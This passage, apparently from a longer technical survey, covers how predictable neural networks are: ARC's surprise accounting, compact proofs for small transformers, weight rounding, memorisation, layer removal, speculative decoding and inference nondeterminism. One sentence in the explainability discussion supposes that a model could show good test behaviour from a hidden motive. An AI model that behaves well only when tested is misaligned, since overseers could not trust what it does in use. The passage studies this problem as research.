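ARC's example is a logic circuit with eight true-or-false inputs that outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations. With no explanation, each output is treated as a coin toss that came up TRUE, for a total of 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Counting that observation adds 1 bit but reduces the bits for the outputs to 256 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 106, so the total falls to about 107. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact negation of the top half, which fully explains the output because "A or not A" is always true. Checking this takes 22 more yes-or-no observations, which brings the total to 23 bits.

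For the 10-parameter network, the researchers counted 14 bits for the signs and sizes of the weights and 4 bits for comparing coefficients in the four outer cases. The coefficients in the two middle cases are nearly equal, which added another 22 bits, 11 for each match to 1 part in 2,048. The total is 40 bits, as surprising as a one-in-a-trillion coincidence. ARC regards a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of selection that training applied. Training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal, so 40 bits plausibly matches the selection it applied.

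A list of cases fails this test in deeper networks. A network with 432 weights of 32 bits each contains 13,824 bits, and training can't have selected more than that. An explanation that lists 39,366 cases at one bit each would be almost three times as long as the network.

### Simple algorithms in larger networks

Researchers have analysed some much larger networks more successfully. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Calculated from their dimensions, these networks have about 8,300 parameters each, 19 times as many as the network ARC failed to analyse completely.

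The attention stage in these networks gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number smaller by one, so the largest number dominates and the network copies it to the output. The researchers used this to write programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs. The table shows how much computation some of these proofs require and the minimum accuracy they guarantee, averaged over the 151 networks.

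| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% (exact) |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Bound parts of the network separately | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding the bounds | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average of what each number contributes. If the network is right whenever the list contains only the maximum, the last number and one other value, it is also right on mixtures of such lists. This reduces the cases to check from 64⁴ to around 64³. The faster proofs avoid checking even these cases by assuming that separate parts of the network always combine in the worst possible way, which weakens the guarantee. A better understanding of the network recovered some of this loss. The guarantee rises from 34.9% to 70.2%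 when the proof uses the fact that one part of the network varies much more with one number than with another.

The saving is smaller than it appears in the table. The figure for checking every input equals 8 million operations per input, but a pass through a network of this size needs only about 70,000 by the two-operations rule. Checking every input efficiently would take about 10¹² operations, roughly 30,000 times as many as the 95.3% proof.

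Sampling is also the better way to estimate average accuracy here. The computation used for the 95.3% proof would be enough to test the network on about 500 random inputs. If the network got them all right, a forecaster could be 95% confident that its error rate was below 0.6%. The proof only shows that the error rate is at most 4.7%, but that bound is certain, so compact proofs are useful as a faster way to get a guarantee.

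Two other studies cover networks that learned a mathematical operation. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied one-layer transformers that add two numbers a and b and give the remainder after division by 59. These networks have roughly 200,000 parameters. They represent each number as an angle, as on a clock face, at a handful of different speeds. Earlier researchers had worked out most of the algorithm, but had only checked by trying every input that the 512 neurons in the middle doubled an angle. Yip and colleagues found out how. Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle to an approximation of the integral

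∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)),

taken over a full circle, where k sets the speed and c is a possible answer. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct sum.

In the main network, the neurons' sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. A proof that uses each neuron once, without running any inputs, gave an upper bound on this difference of 48% to 70%, depending on the speed. The bound is loose because the proof adds up the errors of all the rectangles, when many of them cancel. In 100 of 151 training runs, every neuron used the same speed for its input and its output, and in those runs the integral fitted closely for 82% of the speeds.

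The integral suggests that extra neurons could make such a network easier to predict. With evenly spaced rectangles, doubling the number of neurons halves the proof's error bound and only doubles its computation. Yip and colleagues trained only networks with 512 neurons, so this is still a deduction from their formula.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, looked at networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements and so 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had published conflicting explanations of how such networks work. The new study turned its own explanation into a proof in three steps:

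1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much its score for the right answer exceeds its score for any other.
3. Bound how far the real network's scores are from the idealised ones. If the gap is too small to overturn the margin, the real network is right.

The idealised network is so symmetrical that the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs. But the complete proof ran only three times as fast as checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the trained networks. Neither earlier explanation produced a useful guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs because they test both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

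### Worst-case errors

The fastest proofs for the largest-of-four networks had a problem that could get worse with size. One table of attention weights is the product of four smaller tables, and a simple pattern describes the product well. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each of the four separately, they had to allow for the leftover errors combining in the worst way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, every added layer would loosen the guarantee.

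ARC considers proofs unworkable for large networks because it is hard to prove that structure is absent. For instance, nobody can prove that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though nobody knows of a reason to expect anything else. ARC instead assumes that parts of a network are unrelated until someone points out a connection, and accepts a best guess rather than a guarantee.

Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) uses the weights of a transformer that finds the largest of ten numbers to estimate its accuracy, measured as the average probability it gives to the right answer. The estimate was 0.99992 and the actual accuracy was 0.99990, which is much closer than the proofs came on the four-number version. The estimates were worse for 100 copies of the network with noise added to their weights, averaging 2.5 percentage points too high. Testing a copy on a few hundred samples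 would typically give a closer estimate.

### Size or untidiness

Parameter count does not explain which networks researchers managed to analyse. The modular-addition networks have hundreds of times as many parameters as the 16-neuron network, which has 432, but their algorithm fits in one equation. The 22-neuron network that ARC designed by hand has 726 parameters. It does the same task as the 16-neuron network more accurately, and its designers know what its features are for.

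A shortage of neurons may cause some of the untidiness. ARC's design needs 22 neurons to compute all ten maxima that each leave out one number. The trained network had only 16, so it had to combine neurons' roles or use another method. Nobody has shown that larger networks trained on this task are tidier, but testing this would take little compute.

Depth is the other likely cause. The networks in the three proof studies have a single layer (one hidden layer for the group networks), while the 432-parameter network applies its weights ten times in a row. ARC's three examples grow in both width and number of steps, so we cannot separate the two effects by comparing them. ARC also sets a different standard by asking for an estimate as efficient as sampling, which the compact proofs do not provide either. By that standard, the analyses of the larger networks are less successful than the networks'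 neat algorithms suggest.

### Whether an explanation must exist

An untidy network might have an explanation that nobody has found, or it might have none. ARC expects surprising behaviour to have a cause, following the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which never send two different inputs to the same output.

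For a circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If their outputs were random, about a thousand would also end in ten zeros, and the chance that none did would be around 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits have this property, such as one that flips every bit, but they seem to need a special structure.

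The conjecture is that some fast checking program accepts every circuit with the property when given the right short piece of advice, but rejects 99% of random circuits whatever advice it is given. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which would mean that every formula without a solution has a short proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists doubt that. The 99% version allows the checker to wrongly accept a few circuits, so the advice can be strong evidence instead of a proof. *Amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* shows that, with one additional assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself.

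Nobody has proved or refuted it, and ARC suspects that if it is true, it cannot be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics. A refutation might lead ARC to give up its belief that networks are explainable in this sense. Critics point to the Hadamard conjecture, a simple statement about tables of +1s and −1s that mathematicians widely believe. ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason why it should be true and found none.

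The principle, if true, implies only that short advice exists, and finding it could still take an enormous amount of computation. ARC hopes to avoid a search by building the explanation alongside the network. The explanation would start as a general template with adjustable numbers, and an automatic procedure would tune them to reduce total surprise while training tunes the weights. Winer also argues for building the explanation during training because the finished weights could, in principle, have structure that no practical analysis can find.

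The main objection, from a former ARC researcher among others, is that language models learn many facts that have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words appeared together in its training text. Anyone explaining the network has to accept that as a brute fact, but must not accept the model's good behaviour in tests in the same way, because a hidden motive could produce the same behaviour. It is unclear how to decide which facts can be accepted without explanation. A model might also have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A procedure that rewards short explanations could then devote its computation to rediscovering gravity, which the model never used.

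Supporters reply that a network in training already memorises some facts and derives others from general patterns, and that a well-designed search could follow the same division. They concede that any realistic use will have to deal with brute facts. The issue does not arise for networks that find the second-largest number, because their task is exactly defined and does not depend on the outside world.

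The matching sampling principle limits the search to a fixed multiple of the computation used in training. If the search has to find connections that training never made, it could exceed any such limit as networks grow. It could then fail to explain large networks within the limit, even though each has a short explanation.

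## How far trained networks can be compressed or imitated

Calling a network "hard to compress" can mean that its behaviour has no short description or that there is no quick way to compute that behaviour. Only the second directly affects how much work a prediction takes, but people often conflate the two when arguing about whether large networks are predictable.

### Short descriptions and quick computations

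AlphaZero learned its board games without studying human play. As Winer points out, a short program containing the rules, the training procedure and a random seed therefore completely describes it in principle. But anyone who had only that program would have to repeat thousands of hours of training on specialised chips before predicting a move.

A description can also be very long and quick to use. The table compares three ways of specifying what AlphaZero's network does.

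| Description | Length | Work to find one output |
|---|---|---|
| Training program and seed | Very short | The whole training run, then one pass |
| Weights | A few bits or bytes per parameter | One pass |
| List of the output for every position | Too long to store | One look-up |

In *Logical Depth and Physical Complexity* (1988), Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, proposed a measure that combines a program's length with its running time. The logical depth of an object is roughly the time its shortest program, or one only slightly longer, takes to produce it. A million zeros have little logical depth because a tiny program can print them quickly. A million coin tosses also have little, because their shortest program just prints a stored list of the results. AlphaZero's weights have great logical depth if every short program that produces them has to do something like the original training.

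This kind of depth doesn't hinder a forecaster who already has the weights. Training GPT-3 took nearly a trillion times as many operations as processing one token, but a forecaster with the weights doesn't have to repeat the training. Winer suggests that a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before, might be the kind of advice that ARC's estimators need, though this is still a guess.

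Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, build a limit on computation into the definition of information. Given some data and a time limit, they consider every program that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, and choose the one with the smallest total of

length of the program + expected bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities.

The first term, called epiplexity, measures the structure that an observer with that much time can use. The second measures what still looks random to that observer.

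Finzi and colleagues estimated usable structure and randomness in cellular automata by training language models to predict a row of 64 cells 48 steps ahead. The models learned rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, almost immediately, so it had little of either. They made no progress on rule 30, so it counted as nearly all randomness. They improved slowly on rule 54 throughout training, which indicates a lot of usable structure. All three rules are equally short, so a rule's length does not indicate how much a forecaster with limited time can learn.

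The number of steps also matters. In a separate experiment, a transformer learned to predict the result of eight steps of rule 30 essentially perfectly. The failure at 48 steps, like the failure of Wolfram's network, is only weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation shortens a network's description by rounding its weights. Developers usually train language models with 16 bits per weight. With 4 bits, each weight can take only 16 values, usually multiplied by a scale shared across a group of weights. Going from 16 bits to 4 would shrink GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to about 88. The best methods reach 4 bits or fewer with little loss of accuracy.

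A quantised network does as many multiplications as the original, though it often runs faster because the hardware has less data to move. Quantisation is therefore evidence about how short a network's description can be, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to predict the network's output.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured how the damage from rounding varies with size. They trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, then quantised them. The increase in loss (the average error in predicting the next token) fitted the formula

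C × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c),

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, P the number of bits per weight, and the other letters are fitted constants. Each bit removed multiplies the damage by the same factor. The exponents a and b came out similar, so the damage depends mainly on D/N, the amount of data per parameter. For a fixed amount of data, larger models lost less.

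The formula also implies that, past some point, more training makes the quantised model worse, because the extra damage from rounding outweighs what the model gains from the data. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained on more data stores more information in its weights, so rounding destroys more of it. If so, a small model trained on a lot of data is harder to compress than a large one trained on little.

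Later evidence complicates that account. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, quantised hundreds of intermediate versions of public models with up to 32 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Developers usually reduce the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the damage from quantisation stayed roughly level through about 10 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate and rose sharply only when the rate came down.

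Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then trained their own 160-million-parameter model on 10 to 100 billion tokens. The damage from rounding after the final reduction was about the same regardless of the amount of data. In a 70-million-parameter model, the damage still grew with data, but more slowly than under Kumar and colleagues' schedule. Averaging the weights of several versions of a model also reduced the damage. The effect of data per parameter is therefore at least partly due to how training ends, and tolerance to rounding is a rough guide to how much information a network contains.

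Some developers train with rounded weights from the start so the network can adapt to them. Kumar and colleagues found that such a model performs like a full-precision model with fewer parameters, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses the same idea to fit results from models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters. Developers can therefore, within limits, trade bits per weight against the number of weights.

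### Why rounding does so little harm

Many different settings of a network's weights give almost the same behaviour, so a description of the network doesn't have to specify the weights exactly. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) connects this to description length through singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different parameters can produce identical behaviour.

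Imagine a network with two weights, where the loss rises in every direction from its lowest point, like the sides of a bowl. The area of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum is proportional to ε. If the second weight has no effect, the bowl becomes a valley, and the area is proportional to √ε. In general the volume shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. It is 1 for the bowl and ½ for the valley. Specifying a point in the acceptable region takes about

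λ log₂(1/ε) bits,

so making the tolerance 100 times stricter adds 6.6 bits for the bowl and 3.3 for the valley. For a network with d weights, the number of bits per weight is about λ/d times log₂(1/ε). Larger networks therefore need more bits per weight only if λ grows faster than the number of weights.

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of language models with released versions from many points in training. For models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, they found the smallest number of rounding levels that kept the increase in loss below 0.5. Over much of training, this number rose almost linearly with the estimated λ (R² = 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit).

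The fit is impressive but leaves out some training checkpoints. The formula predicts a straight line for the number of bits, which is the logarithm of the number of levels. Over a narrow range, a straight line in bits is hard to tell apart from a straight line in levels. λ is also an estimate, and Urdshals and colleagues say it is sensitive to the settings of the estimation procedure.

### How much a network can memorise

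Another way to measure how much information a network's weights hold is to train the network on data that has no pattern. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-style models on random strings of tokens. No part of such a string helps to predict the rest, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have memorised it. They added strings until the total number of memorised bits stopped rising.

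The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing the weights with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average from only 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra precision went unused. The 32-bit results show no steady trend with model size.

| Layers | Width | Parameters | Bits memorised per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 80,400 | 4.23 |
| 8 | 32 | 169,000 | 3.02 |
| 1 | 256 | 1.33 million | 3.12 |
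| 8 | 256 | 6.86 million | 3.96 |

The largest of these networks has 85 times as many parameters as the smallest and memorised 80 times as many bits. The number of bits per parameter depends on the design and the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter when a different family of transformers memorised random labels, but capacity again grew roughly in proportion to size.

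If 3.6 bits per parameter holds for much larger models, GPT-2 XL could memorise about 0.7 gigabytes of random data and GPT-3 about 79 gigabytes. No description of a network that had memorised this much random data could be much shorter than the data. The longest description it could need would still grow only in proportion to its parameter count, as would the compute needed to run it.

Text is not random, and a network trained on it may take far fewer bits to encode. In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) encode a network by recording its training instead of its weights. Their method uses a teacher network that learns from real text and a student network, which is the one being encoded.

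1. The student generates many possible pieces of training text, using a random seed that the person decoding the description also has.
2. A selection rule picks one, in such a way that the picks follow the teacher's probabilities.
3. The description records only the number of the chosen piece.
4. The student trains on that piece, and the process repeats.

When the student and the teacher nearly agree, an early candidate is usually suitable, so its number takes few bits. Each step takes about as many bits as the divergence between the two networks, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's text using the student's probabilities. The calculation does not use the number of parameters.

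For models trained with the usual balance of size and data, the description was about 1 bit per parameter, and this figure fell as models grew. When Qiu and colleagues compared models with equal loss, the larger ones had shorter descriptions, even though the parameter count rose a hundredfold. The larger models learned more from each example, so they needed less guidance from the teacher. Part of the advantage may come from the extra computation a larger student uses, and the researchers think more computation could also shorten the descriptions of small models.

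This result counts against the idea that larger networks are inherently less compressible. But it doesn't give a forecaster a faster way to predict what a larger network will do, because decoding the description means repeating the student's training. For a model with 100 million parameters and 2 billion training tokens, that takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, as many as running the finished model on 6 billion tokens. The description also specifies the student, which only approximates the teacher. Qiu and colleagues calculated the description's length without producing the description, because writing it out could take impractically long.

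### Facts and skills

Some of the facts a network stores have no short description. The year an obscure museum opened can't be derived from other facts, so apart from lucky guesses, a model can answer correctly only if it has stored the year. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, wrote 1,400 questions about such facts and tested 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count, with an R² of 0.91.

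Newer models usually match the reasoning scores of older models several times their size. Li found no such improvement on obscure facts. Among 100 models with known release dates, accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero and a tenth of the rise expected from the trend in general ability. An estimate of an individual model's size from its score on obscure facts can be off by a factor of three.

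Facts take a lot of storage but little computation. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted Li's scores better than the number of active ones. A large model can therefore store many more facts than a small one without doing much more arithmetic per token. A forecaster who has only a small imitation of the large model will get those facts wrong, and would benefit more from a look-up table than from a better algorithm.

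### Removing layers

Removing layers saves arithmetic as well as storage. In a transformer, each layer adds its result to the running list of numbers for each token, so a layer that adds little can sometimes be left out. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) deleted the block of layers whose input and output were most alike, then briefly retrained the rest of the network to repair the damage.

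Models from Meta's Llama 2 family kept most of their accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test until researchers had removed 45% to 55% of their layers. Accuracy then dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35% for Mistral 7B, 25% for Phi-2 and 20% for the Qwen models. Larger and deeper models could generally lose a larger share of their layers, possibly because they have more layers than they need or because the smaller models had more training per parameter.

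After the repair, the average loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily as more layers were removed, even past the point where Llama-2-70B's test score collapsed. A copy can therefore predict most text nearly as well as the original and still fail on the questions that someone cares about. Removing any layers lowered scores on mathematical word problems.

More retraining recovers only part of the loss. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and retrained them on answers the original models had written. One Llama model with 8 billion parameters kept about 90% of its accuracy on multiple-choice tests but 63% on tasks that required a written answer. The researchers also retrained shortened models specifically on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

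| Model | Original score | Best score after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

Errors have more chances to accumulate in long answers, but that is only part of the explanation. Shrestha and colleagues also asked for the answers to sums such as (7 + 5) − 6 and checked only the first token. Removing a single layer near the middle of the Llama model still caused many mistakes.

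Removing layers modestly reduces the computation needed to predict the original network. A copy with a quarter fewer layers does about three-quarters of the arithmetic. Test scores may overstate how well the copy predicts the original, because two models with the same score can make different mistakes.

### Training a cheaper imitator

In distillation, a developer trains a small student model to reproduce the outputs of a larger teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* fits a formula to the student's loss. With enough parameters and training data, the student's loss approaches the teacher's. For a student of limited size, a more capable teacher helps up to a point, after which further improvement in the teacher makes the student worse.

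That point depends on how capable the student is relative to the teacher, so the formula gives no fixed size at which a teacher becomes impossible to imitate. But a forecaster who keeps the same small student while the teacher improves can expect the imitation to fail eventually.

Erdil reported that by the end of 2024, open models with 70 billion and 123 billion parameters had better overall benchmark scores than the original GPT-4. If GPT-4 uses about 275 billion parameters per token, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about a quarter of the arithmetic per token. Erdil thought that distillation from larger models had probably helped companies shrink their own models, including GPT-4o. None of this shows that a 70-billion-parameter model can predict what GPT-4 will write, because a model can outscore GPT-4 by answering differently.

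### How often a small model guesses right

Speculative decoding measures agreement between two models token by token. Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias of Google described it in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) as a way to produce text faster. A small draft model writes several tokens, and the large target model checks them in one parallel pass.

Let q(x) be the probability that the draft model gives to token x, and p(x) the probability that the target gives to it. The program accepts a drafted token x with probability

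min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

If the large model rejects a drafted token, it discards the rest of the draft and samples a replacement from the tokens whose probability under the large model, p(x), exceeds their probability under the draft model, q(x). Each of these tokens is chosen with probability proportional to p(x) − q(x).

Suppose the target gives "Paris" 70%, "the" 20% and "a" 10%, while the draft model gives them 50%, 40% and 10%. The program always accepts "Paris" and "a". It accepts "the" half the time, so it rejects 20% of drafts overall. "Paris" is the only token the draft model underrates, so it replaces every rejected one. The program therefore outputs "Paris" with probability 50% + 20% = 70%, the same as the target alone. The same calculation works for any probabilities, so the method's output always has the same distribution as the target's.

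The acceptance rate here is 80%. In general, it is the sum over all tokens of the smaller of p(x) and q(x), which is 1 when the two models assign the same probability to every token and 0 when no token has a nonzero probability under both.

If the draft model writes four tokens at a time, and the program accepts each one with an independent probability of 80%, the average number of tokens produced per round is

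1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ ≈ 3.36.

The 1 is the token that the target always supplies itself, either to replace a rejected draft token or to follow the last accepted one. If a draft pass takes a twentieth as long as a target pass, and the target can check five positions in the time it takes to produce one token, a round takes as long as 1.2 target passes and the text appears 2.8 times as fast.

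Speculative decoding saves time but increases the amount of arithmetic. The target model processes five positions to produce 3.36 tokens on average, so with drafting included, each token takes about 1.55 times as many operations as in ordinary decoding. It still saves time because the target's hardware would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory. Speculative decoding doesn't reduce the computation needed to predict the target's output, but its acceptance rate shows how well the draft model would predict that output on its own.

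Leviathan and colleagues found that target models typically accepted 50% to 90% of the tokens proposed by draft models about a hundred times smaller, depending on the task. The upper end of that range is high, given that sampling from the target's probabilities is partly random. Most tokens are easy to predict because grammar, repetition or the preceding words nearly determine them, and the smaller model has learned those patterns too.

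### Whether agreement survives growth

By a standard inequality, the share of rejected tokens is at most √(0.35 × D), where D is the divergence that Qiu and colleagues measured, in bits per token. Two models that diverge by 0.1 bits per token, for example, must have an acceptance rate of at least 81%.

This makes it possible to reason about larger models. Researchers often describe a language model's loss with the formula

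E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is again the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and E the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. As the target grows and trains on more data, its predictions approach those of the perfect predictor. A draft model of fixed size stays a fixed distance from the perfect predictor, so its disagreement with the target should level off instead of growing without limit. The target's running cost has no such ceiling, which means that the draft model's saving keeps increasing.

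If both models grow in proportion, they should agree more often. With α = 0.3, making both ten times larger halves the part of the gap in loss that is due to size. Qiu and colleagues found that the gap in loss between their teachers and students was about equal to the divergence. If that also holds for models of different sizes, approximately predicting the next token gets relatively easier with scale.

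The argument applies to text like the training data and to models trained only to predict such text. Further training for conversation or problem-solving can make two models differ in ways the formula does not cover. An average over tokens also gives every token equal weight. Suppose two models agree 99% of the time on 950 tokens of a worked solution and 20% on the other 50, which contain the results of the calculations. The overall acceptance rate is 95%, but the draft model will almost certainly get the solution wrong. In the layer-removal experiments, arithmetic failed while the average loss barely changed, which suggests that this happens in practice.

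The acceptance rate is almost useless for rare outputs. If the target model produces a dangerous token once in a million and the draft model never does, the difference lowers the acceptance rate by at most 0.0001 percentage points.

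## Predicting single answers of language models

A small draft model can predict most of a larger model's next tokens, which is why speculative decoding works. But an answer may run to thousands of tokens, and one different token can change everything after it. People can try to predict a whole answer, or just whether it will be right, by running the model in advance, prompting a model for a prediction, or relying on human judgement.

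An answer is hard to compute if finding it takes a lot of arithmetic, and hard to predict if people can't guess it from what they know, even when one short run of the model would reveal it. A larger model's answers could become harder to compute without becoming harder to predict, or the reverse.

### Running the model again

A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable one, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test of this on Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion parameters. The researchers entered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time, and got 80 different answers.

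All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They first differed at his birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After further splits there were 80 distinct answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. Two runs would therefore match entirely less than 8% of the time.

Rounding causes these splits. Computers store the numbers inside a network to a few significant digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still leaves 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

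The order varies because a server processes many users' requests together, and the program divides its sums among the chip's cores differently depending on how many requests there are. Thinking Machines found that the result of an ordinary forward pass doesn't depend on the unpredictable order in which the cores finish, which had been a common explanation for the variation. If a server receives exactly the same set of requests again, it produces the same outputs. The model looks random to a single user because they can't see how busy the server is.

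Such tiny errors matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a case in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, while in another "know" had 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. After the outputs differ by one word, each run is continuing a different text, so the outputs can differ more and more even if all later arithmetic is exact.

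Two runs are more likely to split during a longer answer. If they have a chance h of splitting at each token, they still match after n tokens with probability (1 − h)ⁿ. If h is 1 in 400, about 8% of 1,000-token answers match, and practically no 10,000-token answers do.

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero on 12 set-ups, which differed in the type of chip, the number of chips and the number of requests processed together. They also varied the precision of the arithmetic. BF16, the usual format for language models, keeps between two and three significant digits, FP16 about three and FP32 about seven. The table gives the results for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on 500 mathematics problems.

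| Format | Problems where the 12 answers differed | Average position of the first difference | Standard deviation of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 99.6% | token 65 | 1.04 points |
| FP16 | 86.0% | token 395 | 1.12 points |
| FP32 | 5.8% | token 1,826 | 0.12 points |

(The paper's main text puts the FP32 share at 2.2%, and the 5.8% comes from its appendix.)

In BF16 the 12 set-ups almost never produced exactly the same text, but the model's accuracy hardly changed. A small change in wording, such as "that" for "the", rarely turns a right answer into a wrong one. Scores were much less stable on AIME'24, a set of 30 hard competition problems, where each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. The same model's accuracy on this set had a standard deviation of 9 points, and its answers to a given problem typically varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. For Qwen2.5-7B, which answers without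 long reasoning, the figures were 1.7 points and 211 tokens.

Runs can be made repeatable with moderately more computing resources. Thinking Machines rewrote the program's basic operations so that they always add numbers in the same order, however many requests are processed together. All 1,000 Feynman answers then came out identical. In a speed test on an 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the time for a batch of requests from 26 to 42 seconds, though the new code had been little optimised. The forecaster still needs the same hardware and software as the original run. Computing in FP32 makes answers nearly repeatable across different hardware, but it doubles the time and memory. Yuan and colleagues reduced the memory by a third by storing the weights in 16 bits and converting them to 32 just before use.

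An exact copy of a network reliably predicts its output only if the copy does its additions in the same order, or with enough digits that the order rarely matters. Different serving programs don't meet this condition in practice, and *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) confirmed in repeated tests that their outputs diverge.

Neither Thinking Machines nor Yuan and colleagues compared small and large models on the same prompts, so the effect of size is unknown. Large models need more chips, which could add variation. But when Yuan and colleagues moved from two chips to four, the variation in token probabilities increased fairly consistently on only one of the two chip types they tried. The risk of variation is clearer for longer answers, but the remedy is to do the same arithmetic more carefully, at perhaps twice the cost.

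### Asking a model to predict itself

A forecaster could ask a model how it would respond to a prompt instead of running it on that prompt. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can answer such questions, and whether a model predicts its own answers better than other models do. In a typical example, the model had to give the next animal in a list, and the question was what the second letter of its answer would be.

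1. The researchers recorded a model's answers to many prompts and fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 30,000 questions about them.
2. They recorded the fine-tuned model's answers and trained a different model on the same number of questions about those.
3. They tested both models on new kinds of prompt, without letting them reason in writing first.

| Target | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
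|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own answers better than the other model did, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. Training GPT-4o on more examples did not close the gap, and its accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000. When Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, its self-predictions also changed, matching its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. The researchers had not trained it on questions about the new behaviour.

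This saves no computation on short answers, because the model has to read the whole original prompt plus a question about it. Running the model on the prompt alone takes less work and gives the actual answer. Binder and colleagues make the same point about their tasks.

Self-prediction could save computation on long answers. If a 50-token prompt asks for a film review that would run to 300 tokens, asking the model in 20 tokens whether the review would be favourable takes about a fifth of the arithmetic of writing it. But on questions like this the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. They also failed to predict the length of their responses and the name of the main character in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suspect that a model predicts itself by working out its answer internally and then reading off the property it was asked about. A model can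 do this in a single pass for one word, but not for a whole review.

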